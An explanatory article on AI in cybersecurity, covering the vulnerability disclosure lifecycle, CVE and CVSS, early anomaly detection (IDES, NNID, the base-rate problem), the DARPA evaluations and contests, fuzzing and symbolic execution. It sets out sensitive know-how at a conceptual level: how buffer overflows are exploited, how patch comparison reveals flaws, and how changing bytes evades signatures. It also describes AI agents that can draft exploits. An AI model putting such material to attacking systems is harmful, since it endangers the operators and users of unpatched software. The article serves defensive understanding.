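# AI in cybersecurity, from anomaly detection to finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits

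## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them against people who try to read, change, steal or disable them without permission. Artificial intelligence has been used for this since the 1980s, when researchers began to use statistics to find suspicious behaviour in logs of computer use. Machine learning followed, in which a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code and can produce both, arrived in the 2020s. According to OpenSSF's guide *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), these models now find flaws, write fixes and review code faster than any human team could.

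Some security tools watch for attacks in progress. They read logs and network traffic and raise an alarm when something matches a known attack pattern or, in anomaly detection, when behaviour departs from what the tool has learned is normal. Other tools look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them before attackers use them. Detection can catch an intruder using a previously unseen method, but only after the attack has begun. Fixing a flaw permanently closes one way in but leaves any others open. AI was first used in security to detect attacks, but most of the recent change concerns software flaws.

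### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find such flaws work with the software's makers. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of security policy, and adds that the policy may be implicit. For example, a flaw that lets strangers read the payroll is a vulnerability even if no written rule forbids them to read it.

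The buffer overflow is a simple example. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside to hold data. Suppose a server program asks visitors for a user name and sets aside 32 bytes for it, enough for 32 letters, because the programmer assumed that nobody has a longer name. In a language such as C, the program does not check whether the data fit unless the programmer writes the check. Without that check, if a visitor sends 200 letters, the program copies all of them and writes the last 168 into the memory next to the buffer.

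The harm depends on what the surplus letters overwrite. If they overwrite other data, those data are now wrong, and the program may crash. But memory also holds information the program needs to run, including the address of the instruction it must return to after handling the name. If the letters overwrite that address, the visitor who chose them determines what the program does next. The *Secure by Design Alert* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI in February 2025 lists corrupted data, exposed secrets, crashes and the running of unauthorised code among the possible results.

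An exploit is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Here the vulnerability is the missing length check, and the exploit is a name whose extra letters an attacker has chosen in order to take over the program. Two hundred random letters would probably just crash it. Taking control is often much harder than causing a crash, because software makers have added defenses. For example, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the machine can run) can place a marker value called a canary between the buffer and the return address, and the program stops if that value has changed. Memory-safe languages prevent the error entirely, unless a programmer turns their protections off. CISA and the FBI call buffer overflows "unforgivable" because the remedies are so well known. They acknowledge that rewriting old code in a safer language takes a great deal of effort, and they recommend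 doing it in stages.

Many vulnerabilities involve no memory error, such as an administrator's page that opens without a password. A memory error is also not always a vulnerability. If only the machine's owner can enter the overlong name that causes an overflow, the overflow is an ordinary bug, because the owner is already allowed to do anything on the machine. So anyone judging a report of a flaw has to check both whether the code is faulty and who can reach it.

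### From discovery to installation

People find flaws by reading code, by static analysis and by fuzzing. Static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on many altered inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer would probably catch the user-name flaw early, since overlong inputs are obvious to try. The finder then has to confirm the flaw by running the program, sending the long name and checking that data end up where they should not. Code that demonstrates how an attack would work is called a proof of concept, and finders and software makers routinely exchange it in private.

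Whoever finds the flaw then reports it to the vendor, CERT/CC's term for whoever makes or maintains the software. In an open-source project, that means a maintainer, who is responsible for accepting changes to the code and is often an unpaid volunteer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, describes the ideal report as a minimal proof of concept with an explanation and an assessment of the damage. The agencies want vendors to reply within a stated time, such as two or three business days, and to promise not to take researchers to court for good-faith work, because researchers have faced various threats for it.

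The vendor now confirms the flaw again. This check is needed because some reports, according to CERT/CC, are too vague to reproduce, some are full of irrelevant detail, and others describe flaws the vendor already knows about or has partly fixed. Vendors also usually receive more valid reports than they have time to handle, so someone has to prioritize them, a process called triage.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, set its deadline at 90 days when it started in 2014. People disagree about how long the finder should wait, and CERT/CC does not think there is a formula for it. Publishing before users have any remedy helps attackers. But during a long wait someone else may find the same flaw, and each additional party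 who knows about it makes a leak more likely. For both reasons, CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce the risk. The chance of a second discovery presumably rises when many people can point similar AI models at the same public code, which would make long embargoes harder to defend than they were in 2014.

A single line that rejects any name over 32 letters might fix the user-name program, but other fixes require changes to many files. Wheeler warns in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that a change can block the reported input and still leave the flaw in place. The agencies advise developers to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product and to let whoever found the flaw test the fix before release.

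Around this time the flaw gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. An entry in the catalogue is also called a CVE. Before the catalogue existed, each vendor and database used its own label, and one flaw could have a dozen names, according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026). An identifier such as CVE-2026-109618 consists of the prefix, a year and a serial number. The year is when the number was reserved or the flaw was disclosed, so a flaw introduced in 1998 and reported today gets the current year. More than 530 organisations, most of them software vendors, can issue numbers within their own field, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the programme under contract to CISA. The issuer often reserves a number weeks ahead and publishes the record, with a description and the affected versions, once a patch or another remedy is available.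 An entry shows that someone disclosed a flaw, but not that the flaw matters. The catalogue opened in 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000, with nearly 82,000 records published in 2026 by 20 October.

After the vendor releases the repaired version and an advisory, the people who run the software have to learn of the release, test it against their own systems and install it on each machine. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, reduces the sequence to AI scanning, triage, fixing and installation. CNCF complained in April 2026 that all the attention was going to scanning while projects were already completely stuck at triage. Finding flaws faster does not protect users until triage, fixing and installation speed up too.

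### Exposure before and after the fix

Users are exposed to a flaw before a fix exists and again after its release, until they install it.

A vulnerability is called a zero-day until the software's makers release a fix, whether or not they know about it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to fix it. Users may not know of the danger, and those who do can do little except switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine from the internet.

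After a fix is released, each machine stays exposed until it gets the update. Machines get it at different times, and some never do.

Attackers use both periods. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security firm VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), counts 495 vulnerabilities added to the firm's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 116 of them (23.4%), there was evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE record was published. Because a record usually comes out with a fix, that share roughly measures attacks on zero-days, though it is probably too low, since careful attackers may leave no evidence. The rest first showed evidence of attacks after publication, when a fix was presumably available in most cases. The median time from the CVE record's publication to the flaw's addition to the list was 80 days, but the attacks may have begun sooner, because that figure includes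 the time it took someone to notice them.

One reason attacks happen after a fix is released is that the fix shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program. In the user-name program, they would see a new line that refuses names over 32 letters and conclude that the old version accepts longer ones and that something bad happens when it does. With open-source software this comparison takes no special skill, because the project publishes its changes line by line. With commercial software the attacker has to compare the machine code, which is slower. Either way, the attacker has to study only a few lines instead of searching a million, and every machine without the update is still a target. When it issued new patching rules to federal agencies in June 2026, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation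 of the flaw it fixes.

A vendor might try to avoid this with a silent fix, repairing the flaw without mentioning it, but CISA and its partners ask vendors not to do so. Attackers who compare versions will find the change anyway, while users who see no security notice have no reason to update quickly.

### Severity scores and lists of exploited flaws

With hundreds of new CVE records a day, nobody can install every fix at once, so people need a way to choose. The most familiar is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In the current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". Most providers quote the base score, which combines how hard the flaw is to use with how much harm it can do, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. The difficulty depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or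 must touch the machine, and whether the attacker needs an account or a user who clicks on something. The user-name flaw would score near the top if it gave any stranger on the internet control of the server, and lower if only employees with an account could reach the program.

A CVSS score does not measure whether anyone will attack. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NVD, the US government database that adds scores to CVE records, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD supplies only base scores, which leave out the optional parts of CVSS that account for current threats or a particular organisation's situation. It also assumes the worst when information is missing, so a flaw gets a 10.0 if the vendor discloses no details. The disclosure guide from CISA and its partners incorrectly describes CVSS as an estimate of impact and of the likelihood of exploitation. The base score covers how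 easy an attack would be, and many easy attacks never happen.

Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities record flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. CISA keeps the best-known one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users can take a clear action to address it, such as installing an update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, including those on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to draw attackers, but publishing a proof of concept or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not. In October 2026 the list had 1,754 entries, under 0.6% of the CVE catalogue.

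VulnCheck keeps a separate, more inclusive list, which gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck itself saw attacks on 61 of them, against vulnerable machines it runs as bait, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list by the time of Garrity's count. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it has an interest in showing that the free government list is incomplete. Still, the gap is wide enough that a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it, and any claim about how many flaws attackers use depends on which list it is based on.

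CISA's June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to prioritize patches by whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives the attacker. When all four factors indicate high risk, agencies have three days to patch, as Smith reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026).

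### Agents and dual use

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading their results before choosing its next step. An ordinary program around the model supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests, and adds each result to the text the model reads next.

An agent might be given the source code of the user-name program, an isolated computer to run it on, and an instruction to look for memory errors. The model might first request a list of files and then the one that handles logins. It finds a 32-byte buffer with no length check and writes a short script that sends a 200-letter name. The surrounding program runs the script and returns the result. If the server responds normally, an earlier step may have shortened the name, so the model looks for that step and a way around it. If the server crashes,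 the model can run it again under a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which monitors a program's memory use and reports any write outside a buffer. The model then drafts a report, a repair or an exploit, depending on the instruction.

A fuzzer could have found the same crash by trying many inputs, but it would not have explained why the program failed. The agent can work from what the code is supposed to do, so it can also look for flaws that never cause a crash, such as the administrator's page without a password. However, a model can also write a fluent, detailed report of a flaw that does not exist, so its report is only a candidate finding until someone else confirms it. An AddressSanitizer trace is better evidence than the model's claim, though it does not show whether an outside attacker could reach the faulty line.

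This loop can serve both attackers and defenders, which is the dual-use problem. It is hard to see how one could train a model to find a missing length check for a maintainer but overlook it for an attacker. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even writing exploits has a defensive use, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Defenders have an advantage before release, because they can run the agent on their code while no attacker can reach the flaws. A flaw they remove then never needs a CVE, an embargo or an update. Once software is in use, the advantage tends to shift to attackers. An attacker needs one flaw that works and one machine that still has it. A defender who finds the same flaw on the same day has to report it to the maintainer, wait for a repair and a release, and get the update installed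 on every machine. The release also gives attackers who had missed the flaw a good description of it.

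## Anomaly detection in the 1980s and 1990s

Shared computers have long kept audit logs of who logged in, which programs they ran and which files they opened. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, James P. Anderson proposed in a 1980 technical report for a classified customer that such logs could reveal misuse. But the logs were so large that security officers had to read through stacks of printed records and could spot only a few obvious patterns, as Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) wrote in *IDES*.

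Anderson's report also distinguished between types of attacker. Outsiders without an account tend to generate failed login attempts. A masquerader logs in with someone else's password but probably behaves differently from the account's owner, and Anderson suggested looking for that difference. He had little to offer against authorised users who abuse their own privileges, since their behaviour may never change.

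### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published in 1986 and in a journal version in 1987. She hypothesized that anyone exploiting a system's vulnerabilities has to use the system abnormally, so unusual patterns of use reveal the intrusion.

The model has six parts. Subjects carry out actions and are usually users. Objects are the things they act on, such as files, programs and printers. An audit record describes one action. If a payroll clerk opens the salary file at 10:14, the record lists the clerk, the action, the file, any error, the computing resources used and the time. A profile is a statistical description of how a subject normally behaves towards an object. An anomaly record describes a departure from the profile. Activity rules specify when to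 update a profile, test for abnormal behaviour, write an anomaly record or alert the security officer, and they apply when a new record arrives or a period ends. The model doesn't depend on the operating system or on the flaw an intruder uses, so it could in principle detect an attack nobody had seen before.

Denning listed several statistical tests, of which the mean-and-standard-deviation test is the easiest to follow. The program computes the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of past values, and flags a new value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the payroll clerk logged in 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 6, 4 and 5 times on her last ten working days. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. With *d* = 4, the test flags any day with more than 9 logins or with none, so it would flag a day off.

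Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows that a count will fall *d* or more standard deviations from the mean at most 1/*d*² of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 that is 1/16, or 6.25% of days. If the clerk's logins followed a bell curve, the true figure would be nearer 1 in 16,000, but nobody knows in advance that they do, and the test is attractive because it doesn't need that assumption. The bound does assume that the mean and standard deviation are correct and don't change, and ten days give only a rough estimate of either. Raising *d* to 10 lowers the bound to 1%, but an intruder could then log in ten times on top of the clerk's usual five without triggering an alarm.

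A more serious weakness is that an intruder with her password may need to log in only once. That would bring the total to six logins, which no usable value of *d* would flag, so a detector has to look at what people do after they log in.

### IDES

SRI built the design as IDES, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System, with US Navy funding. The first prototype tracked three measures of each user's behaviour, one at a time. By October 1988 it tracked 36: 25 for users, 6 for remote computers that connected to the system, and 5 for the machine as a whole. IDES monitored a DEC mainframe at SRI but ran on two separate workstations, so it didn't slow the mainframe down and was harder for an intruder there to tamper with.

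Some measures, such as session length, are already numbers, but categories, such as the names of the commands a user ran, must be converted before a statistical test can use them. IDES gave each category a rarity score of −ln *p*, where *p* is its share of the user's past activity. In an example from Lunt and colleagues, terminal A accounted for three of the first six terminal uses recorded for a user called Tom, so *p* is 0.5 and the score is 0.69. A file Tom has never opened gets a *p* of 0.001 and a score of 6.9. IDES added up the scores over a session, so one very unusual file stood out even among several ordinary ones.

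IDES then tested all the measures together, taking into account how they had varied together in the past. Heavy processor use and a session without printing may each be normal for Tom, but the combination is odd if his heavy sessions always end in a long printout. The test ran again each time an audit record arrived, because an intruder could do damage in the first minutes of a five-hour session. To avoid alarms over sessions that had only just begun, IDES substituted Tom's usual values wherever the current ones were still lower.

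Other features were meant to keep IDES from flagging innocent changes in behaviour. It tested sessions, so a day off would not raise an alarm, and it kept separate profiles for working days and weekends. Every night it multiplied the weight of the old data by 0.9862, which halves their influence in 50 days, so a clerk who changed jobs would gradually stop looking suspicious. This also helps a patient insider, who can shift his behaviour a little at a time until the misuse he plans fits his profile. SRI planned tests for such trends. It also compared users with their colleagues, since someone who had abused the system from the first day would match his own profile but might not match the average clerk's.

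In 1988 SRI had not yet tested which of the measures in IDES detected intrusions at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and it planned to stage intrusions to find out. It was also adding an expert system with rules describing known vulnerabilities and methods of intrusion. The *NIDES Final Report*, on the successor to IDES, calls such rules more efficient than statistical anomaly detection when an intruder exploits a known vulnerability.

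### A neural network for ten users

Designers of statistical profiles have to decide which measures matter and how to combine them. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. It can therefore learn from data how to combine the measures. *Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks* (Ryan, Lin and Miikkulainen, 1997) describes a system called NNID that took this approach. Earlier researchers had used neural networks to try to predict each user's next command. Ryan and colleagues thought the order of commands mattered less than which commands a user ran and how often, because people who do different work use different programs, and even two people doing the same work may prefer different editors or mail programs.

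They used the logs of a machine with ten users at the University of Texas at Austin. For each user and day, they counted how often the user ran each of the 100 most common commands and put each count on an 11-step scale. These 100 numbers went into the network, which had ten outputs, one per user. The day counted as normal if the output for the account's real owner was the highest and exceeded 0.5, and as an anomaly otherwise. An administrator would run the program at the end of the day, so it could catch an intruder only after the intrusion.

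Twelve days of logging gave 89 user-days. Ryan and colleagues trained the network on 65 and tested it on the other 24, using four random splits. The network misidentified or failed to identify 7% of the legitimate user-days, its false-alarm rate. In all four splits, every false alarm involved the same man, who rarely used the machine and had left only three days of data. More data would have helped with him, but they expected any large system to have some users like that.

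NNID detected 96% of anomalies, but these were random usage patterns, not real attacks. The researchers made 100 of them by drawing each command's count at random from the values in the whole data set. The network rejected 63% because no output reached 0.5, and it attributed the other 37% to one of the ten users. The researchers reasoned that an intruder would be using one particular account, so the network would name a different user, and raise an alarm, nine times in ten. Nine tenths of 37% is about 33%, which brings the total to 96%.

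A random pattern is probably easier to distinguish from normal use than an intruder's activity. Someone who has stolen a password reads mail, lists directories and copies files, as the owner does, and an employee stealing data may run exactly the usual commands on different files. NNID did not record which files a command touched. This protected privacy but also hid that kind of theft. Ryan and colleagues called the test only "suggestive" and said a good sample of real intrusions was impossible to get. They also expected false alarms to become more frequent with hundreds of users, because the network would have to make finer distinctions.

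### The base-rate problem

If a detector catches 96% of intrusions and wrongly flags 7% of normal days, whether it is useful depends on how common intrusions are.

Suppose that one user-day in 1,000 is an intrusion, and take 100,000 user-days. They include 100 intrusions, of which NNID's rate would catch 96. They also include 99,900 normal days, and 7% of those is 6,993. So there are 7,089 alarms, of which 96, or about 1.4%, are real. At an organisation with 1,000 users, an administrator would get about 70 false alarms every day and one real one, with nothing to tell them apart. In symbols, with *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, this is Bayes' theorem:

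P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)]

Detecting every intrusion would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.35% to 1.41%. To make even half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7% to just under 0.1%. When people hear that a test is accurate, they tend to overlook that most of its alarms can still be false, an error that psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

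Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 1999. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the 2000 journal version, describes a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The site produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 normal event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 1 event in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and by then, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

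Axelsson assumed the numbers of records and intrusions, and it is also uncertain how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also acknowledged that his scenario fits a quick attack better than a masquerader who stays logged in for hours and affects many records. This difference matters for systems such as NNID, which look at a whole day at once, but the NNID calculation above already uses whole days and its result is no better.

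Axelsson compared published test results with his target and found that the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Some detectors that relied on known attack patterns came close to the target.

### Misuse detection and the DARPA evaluations

Misuse detection raises an alarm when behaviour matches the known pattern, or signature, of an attack. Choosing a signature involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. For the user-name flaw in the previous section, a signature might be any login name over 32 letters. This catches every variant of the attack, but it also flags users who paste long text into the login field by mistake. The signature might instead be the particular string of bytes in an exploit that attackers have been sharing. This would hardly ever flag an innocent user, but an attacker could evade it by changing a few bytes.

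*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that most of the ten commercial products in a 1999 comparison relied on signatures. The base-rate problem is probably a large part of the reason. Signature products also don't need weeks of training on local behaviour, and each alarm comes with the name of a known attack, so the person who reads it knows what to check. When a new attack appears, the vendor writes a signature and customers download it, but nobody is protected until someone has noticed and described the attack.

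The US military's research agency, DARPA, was funding research on better detectors, and it asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to evaluate them. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated an Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines, and the laboratory inserted attacks into this traffic. Research groups received some weeks of recordings with the attacks labelled, to train or tune their systems, and then two weeks without labels. The laboratory counted how many attacks each system found and how many false alarms it raised.

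The 1998 evaluation used more than 300 attacks of 38 types. In two of the four categories (disabling a service and giving an outsider access to a machine), the best systems caught roughly 80% of the types that had appeared in the training data and under 25% of new ones. So for 1999 the laboratory added many new attacks, stealthy versions of old ones, and a Windows NT machine as a target. It also supplied two weeks of attack-free training data, which anomaly detectors need to learn what is normal.

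The results for new attacks were still poor. At no more than ten false alarms a day, the best systems in each category detected on average 72% of old attacks carried out openly and 19% of new ones. No system detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types. Often the data contained traces of an attack but no rule described them. Some slow network scans stayed below thresholds set for fast ones, and other attacks used a protocol that the detector did not examine. One anomaly detector, a neural network that examined sequences of requests to the operating system, caught all 11 attacks in which a user of the Solaris machine tried to gain an administrator's powers, as many as the best rule-based systems. But this was a small sample from one machine, and the detector was no use against most other kinds of attack.

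The most serious criticism concerned the figure of ten false alarms a day. McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, which deals mainly with the 1998 evaluation, points out that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. On real networks, badly written software sends malformed packets, or floods of packets that look just like an attack, and as far as McHugh could tell the laboratory had included nothing of the kind. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the days he examined, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, ten a day in the simulation would become at least 100 a day in that building. Lippmann and colleagues attribute the low false alarm rates partly to the low volume and steadiness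 of the traffic, and consider a system with hundreds of false alarms a day too expensive to run.

McHugh also objected that scans for weak points were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks but only about a fifth of the attacks in the 1998 evaluation, so an overall detection rate was a poor measure of performance in the field. He added that most attacks targeted a few machines, and a participant who noticed could have ignored the rest. He also criticized the laboratory for comparing the research systems with a simple baseline that it called typical of commercial products, without testing any commercial product. He nevertheless called the work the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation that he knew of. His criticism probably affects the false-alarm figures more than the contrast between old and new attacks, since both kinds of attack ran against the same artificial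 background.

More than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 data by the time of the second evaluation, and a data-mining contest in 1999 used a processed version. Researchers kept testing new detectors on these recordings long after the traffic and attacks had stopped resembling those on real networks.

### Why machine learning struggled

By 2010 researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection, but very little of that work was in use. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on the network monitor Bro, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning was succeeding elsewhere at the time, in product recommendation, reading printed text and spam filtering, so the algorithms themselves were unlikely to be the cause.

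"Outside the Closed World" mainly argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal activity alone and has to treat everything else as suspect, which works only if the training data cover nearly all normal activity. The "closed world" in the title refers to this assumption. Network traffic constantly violates it, because volumes jump, new applications appear and misconfigured machines behave strangely for days.

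Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other applications. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and a spam filter can let doubtful messages through with little harm. In intrusion detection, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can be a disaster, so a detector cannot safely favor either kind of error. A detector also reports only that some activity is unusual, while the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. With Tom's new file in the IDES example, an analyst cannot tell from a score of 6.9 whether Tom has a new assignment or someone else has his password.

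Finally, researchers had little data to test on. Organisations rarely share real traffic because it contains private communications, and the public alternatives were the DARPA recordings and the contest data derived from them, by then a decade old. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful if researchers picked a narrow kind of attack, explained why a given feature of the data should reveal it, and examined what the detector had learned. This goal is much narrower than Denning's hope of catching any intrusion whatever its method, and it brings anomaly detection closer to misuse detection, because someone has to think about the attack beforehand.

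### Language models and logs

IDES and NNID worked on counts and made no use of what a command's name means. Language models can get around this limitation because they have learned from text what words such as "denied" or "timeout" usually mean, so they can make some sense of log messages they have not seen before. LogLLM, a system that Guan, Cao and colleagues described in 2024, uses one language model to turn each log message into a list of numbers and a second, larger one to classify a sequence of messages as normal or anomalous. On four public collections of logs, it scored above 0.9 on F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

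Those data sets come from supercomputers and a distributed file system, and their anomalies are mostly hardware or software failures. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger reviewed the common log data sets in a 2023 paper and found that simple methods already achieve high detection rates on them. High scores on these data sets are therefore weak evidence that a model would notice an intruder who was trying to look normal.

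The base rate is different too. About 2.9% of the sequences in the file-system logs are anomalous. In 100,000 sequences, a detector that found every anomaly and was right in 99% of its alarms would raise about 29 false alarms alongside 2,900 correct ones. At Axelsson's small site, with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms a day, so 94% of the alarms would be false. One person, or a generative model that investigates alerts, could perhaps work through thirty alarms a day, but a site with a hundred times the traffic would have 3,000.

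## The DARPA contests and the first AI finds in real code

Programs that find flaws in other programs are much older than language models. DARPA, which had funded the intrusion-detection evaluations of the 1990s, later held two contests for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, before language models could do useful work on code, and the AI Cyber Challenge ended in 2025. Almost every system in the first contest relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing was still important in the second, but language models had largely replaced symbolic execution.

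### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

A fuzzer that changes inputs blindly seldom gets far into a program, because the program rejects most of them at the first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer therefore records which code each input reaches. It starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes it at random (by flipping a bit, say, or repeating a few bytes) and runs the program on the result. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input to change again later. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. It discards any other input. Then it picks another input and repeats, often thousands of times a second.

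Suppose a program reads image files and checks, one letter at a time, that each file starts with "GIF". Guessing all three bytes at once takes about 16.8 million tries on average. But an input that starts with G passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then look for the I. Once the fuzzer is changing the right byte, each letter takes about 256 tries, so all three take fewer than 800.

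This fails when a partly correct guess reaches nothing new. Take a three-line program in which x is a whole number from 0 to about 4.3 billion:

```
x = read_number()
y = 3 * x + 7
if y == 3000004: crash()
```

Only an input of 999,999 causes the crash. An input of 999,998 reaches the same code as an input of 5, so a basic fuzzer gets no feedback showing that 999,998 is closer. At 1,000 random guesses a second, the fuzzer would need about 50 days on average to find the crash.

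Symbolic execution solves this almost instantly. It treats x as an unknown instead of giving it a value, so after the second line y is 3x + 7. The third line splits the run into two paths, one where 3x + 7 equals 3,000,004 and one where it doesn't. A program called a constraint solver then looks for a value of x that fits each path, and for the crashing path it finds 999,999. The tool drops any path that no value can fit. In an example from *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), one path would need a number that is both at most 0 and greater than 1.

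The number of paths can make symbolic execution impractical. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no checks in a row has more than a billion paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input can add paths without limit. The equations can also become too hard to solve. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) calls constraint solving the main bottleneck on large programs. If the second line above put x through a cryptographic hash, the solver would probably fail. A common compromise is concolic execution, which runs the program on an ordinary input and uses that run to guide the symbolic reasoning.

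Both techniques usually recognise a flaw by the crash it causes, so they miss flaws like the administrator's page without a password unless someone has specified who is allowed to see it.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than 100 teams registered. In the qualifying round of June 2015, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 small programs with built-in flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in 65 of them but came ninth and missed the final. In *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the firm blamed this on one fatal fault in its system.

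Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours. Nobody could touch the machines during the contest. The organisers gave every system the same programs as machine code, without the source code. A system earned points by writing exploits that worked against its rivals' copies of a program and by patching its own copy so that their exploits failed. It lost points if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. The organisers also passed each patch to the rival systems, which could look for a way around it.

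The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had simplified for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services such as receiving data. DECREE had only seven of these calls, while Linux has more than 300, as Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mechanical Phish*, an article about the system that came third. This made symbolic execution much easier, because someone has to write a model of what each call does. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which took place in a desert. They thought the 2016 systems would do as badly on real software as those cars would have done in a city.

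The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by the company's chief executive (Brumley, 2018). This split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often got past a difficult check so that the fuzzer could find the bug behind it.

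Mayhem won $2 million, but it scored only slightly more than a system that did nothing would have. The blog post *the only winning move* (fuzzyll, 2016) reconstructed the scoring from DARPA's data. A system could earn up to 400 points per program in each round. If it left the program alone, it got 200 when no rival had a working exploit and 100 when one did. An idle system would have scored 258,500 over the whole game, enough for third place and $750,000. Mayhem scored 270,042, or 4.5% more, although a fault had kept it from doing anything for about the last 30 rounds. The estimate for an idle system may be too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked against an unpatched machine. Still, several finalists would apparently have scored higher if they had left the programs alone.

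The systems also exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs in the final, according to figures from the security researcher Chris Eagle that Stortz (2017) quotes in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*. Most of these exploits used stack overflows, the same kind of error as the user-name flaw. In at least five of the 20 sets, the systems found a flaw that the organisers had not intended.

Mayhem then played against people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city. LegitBS (2016), the group running the conference's contest, had announced that it would use DARPA's format so that a machine could take part. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, 2% behind the team above it and 37% behind the winner. It had been ahead of some of the human teams on two of the three days.

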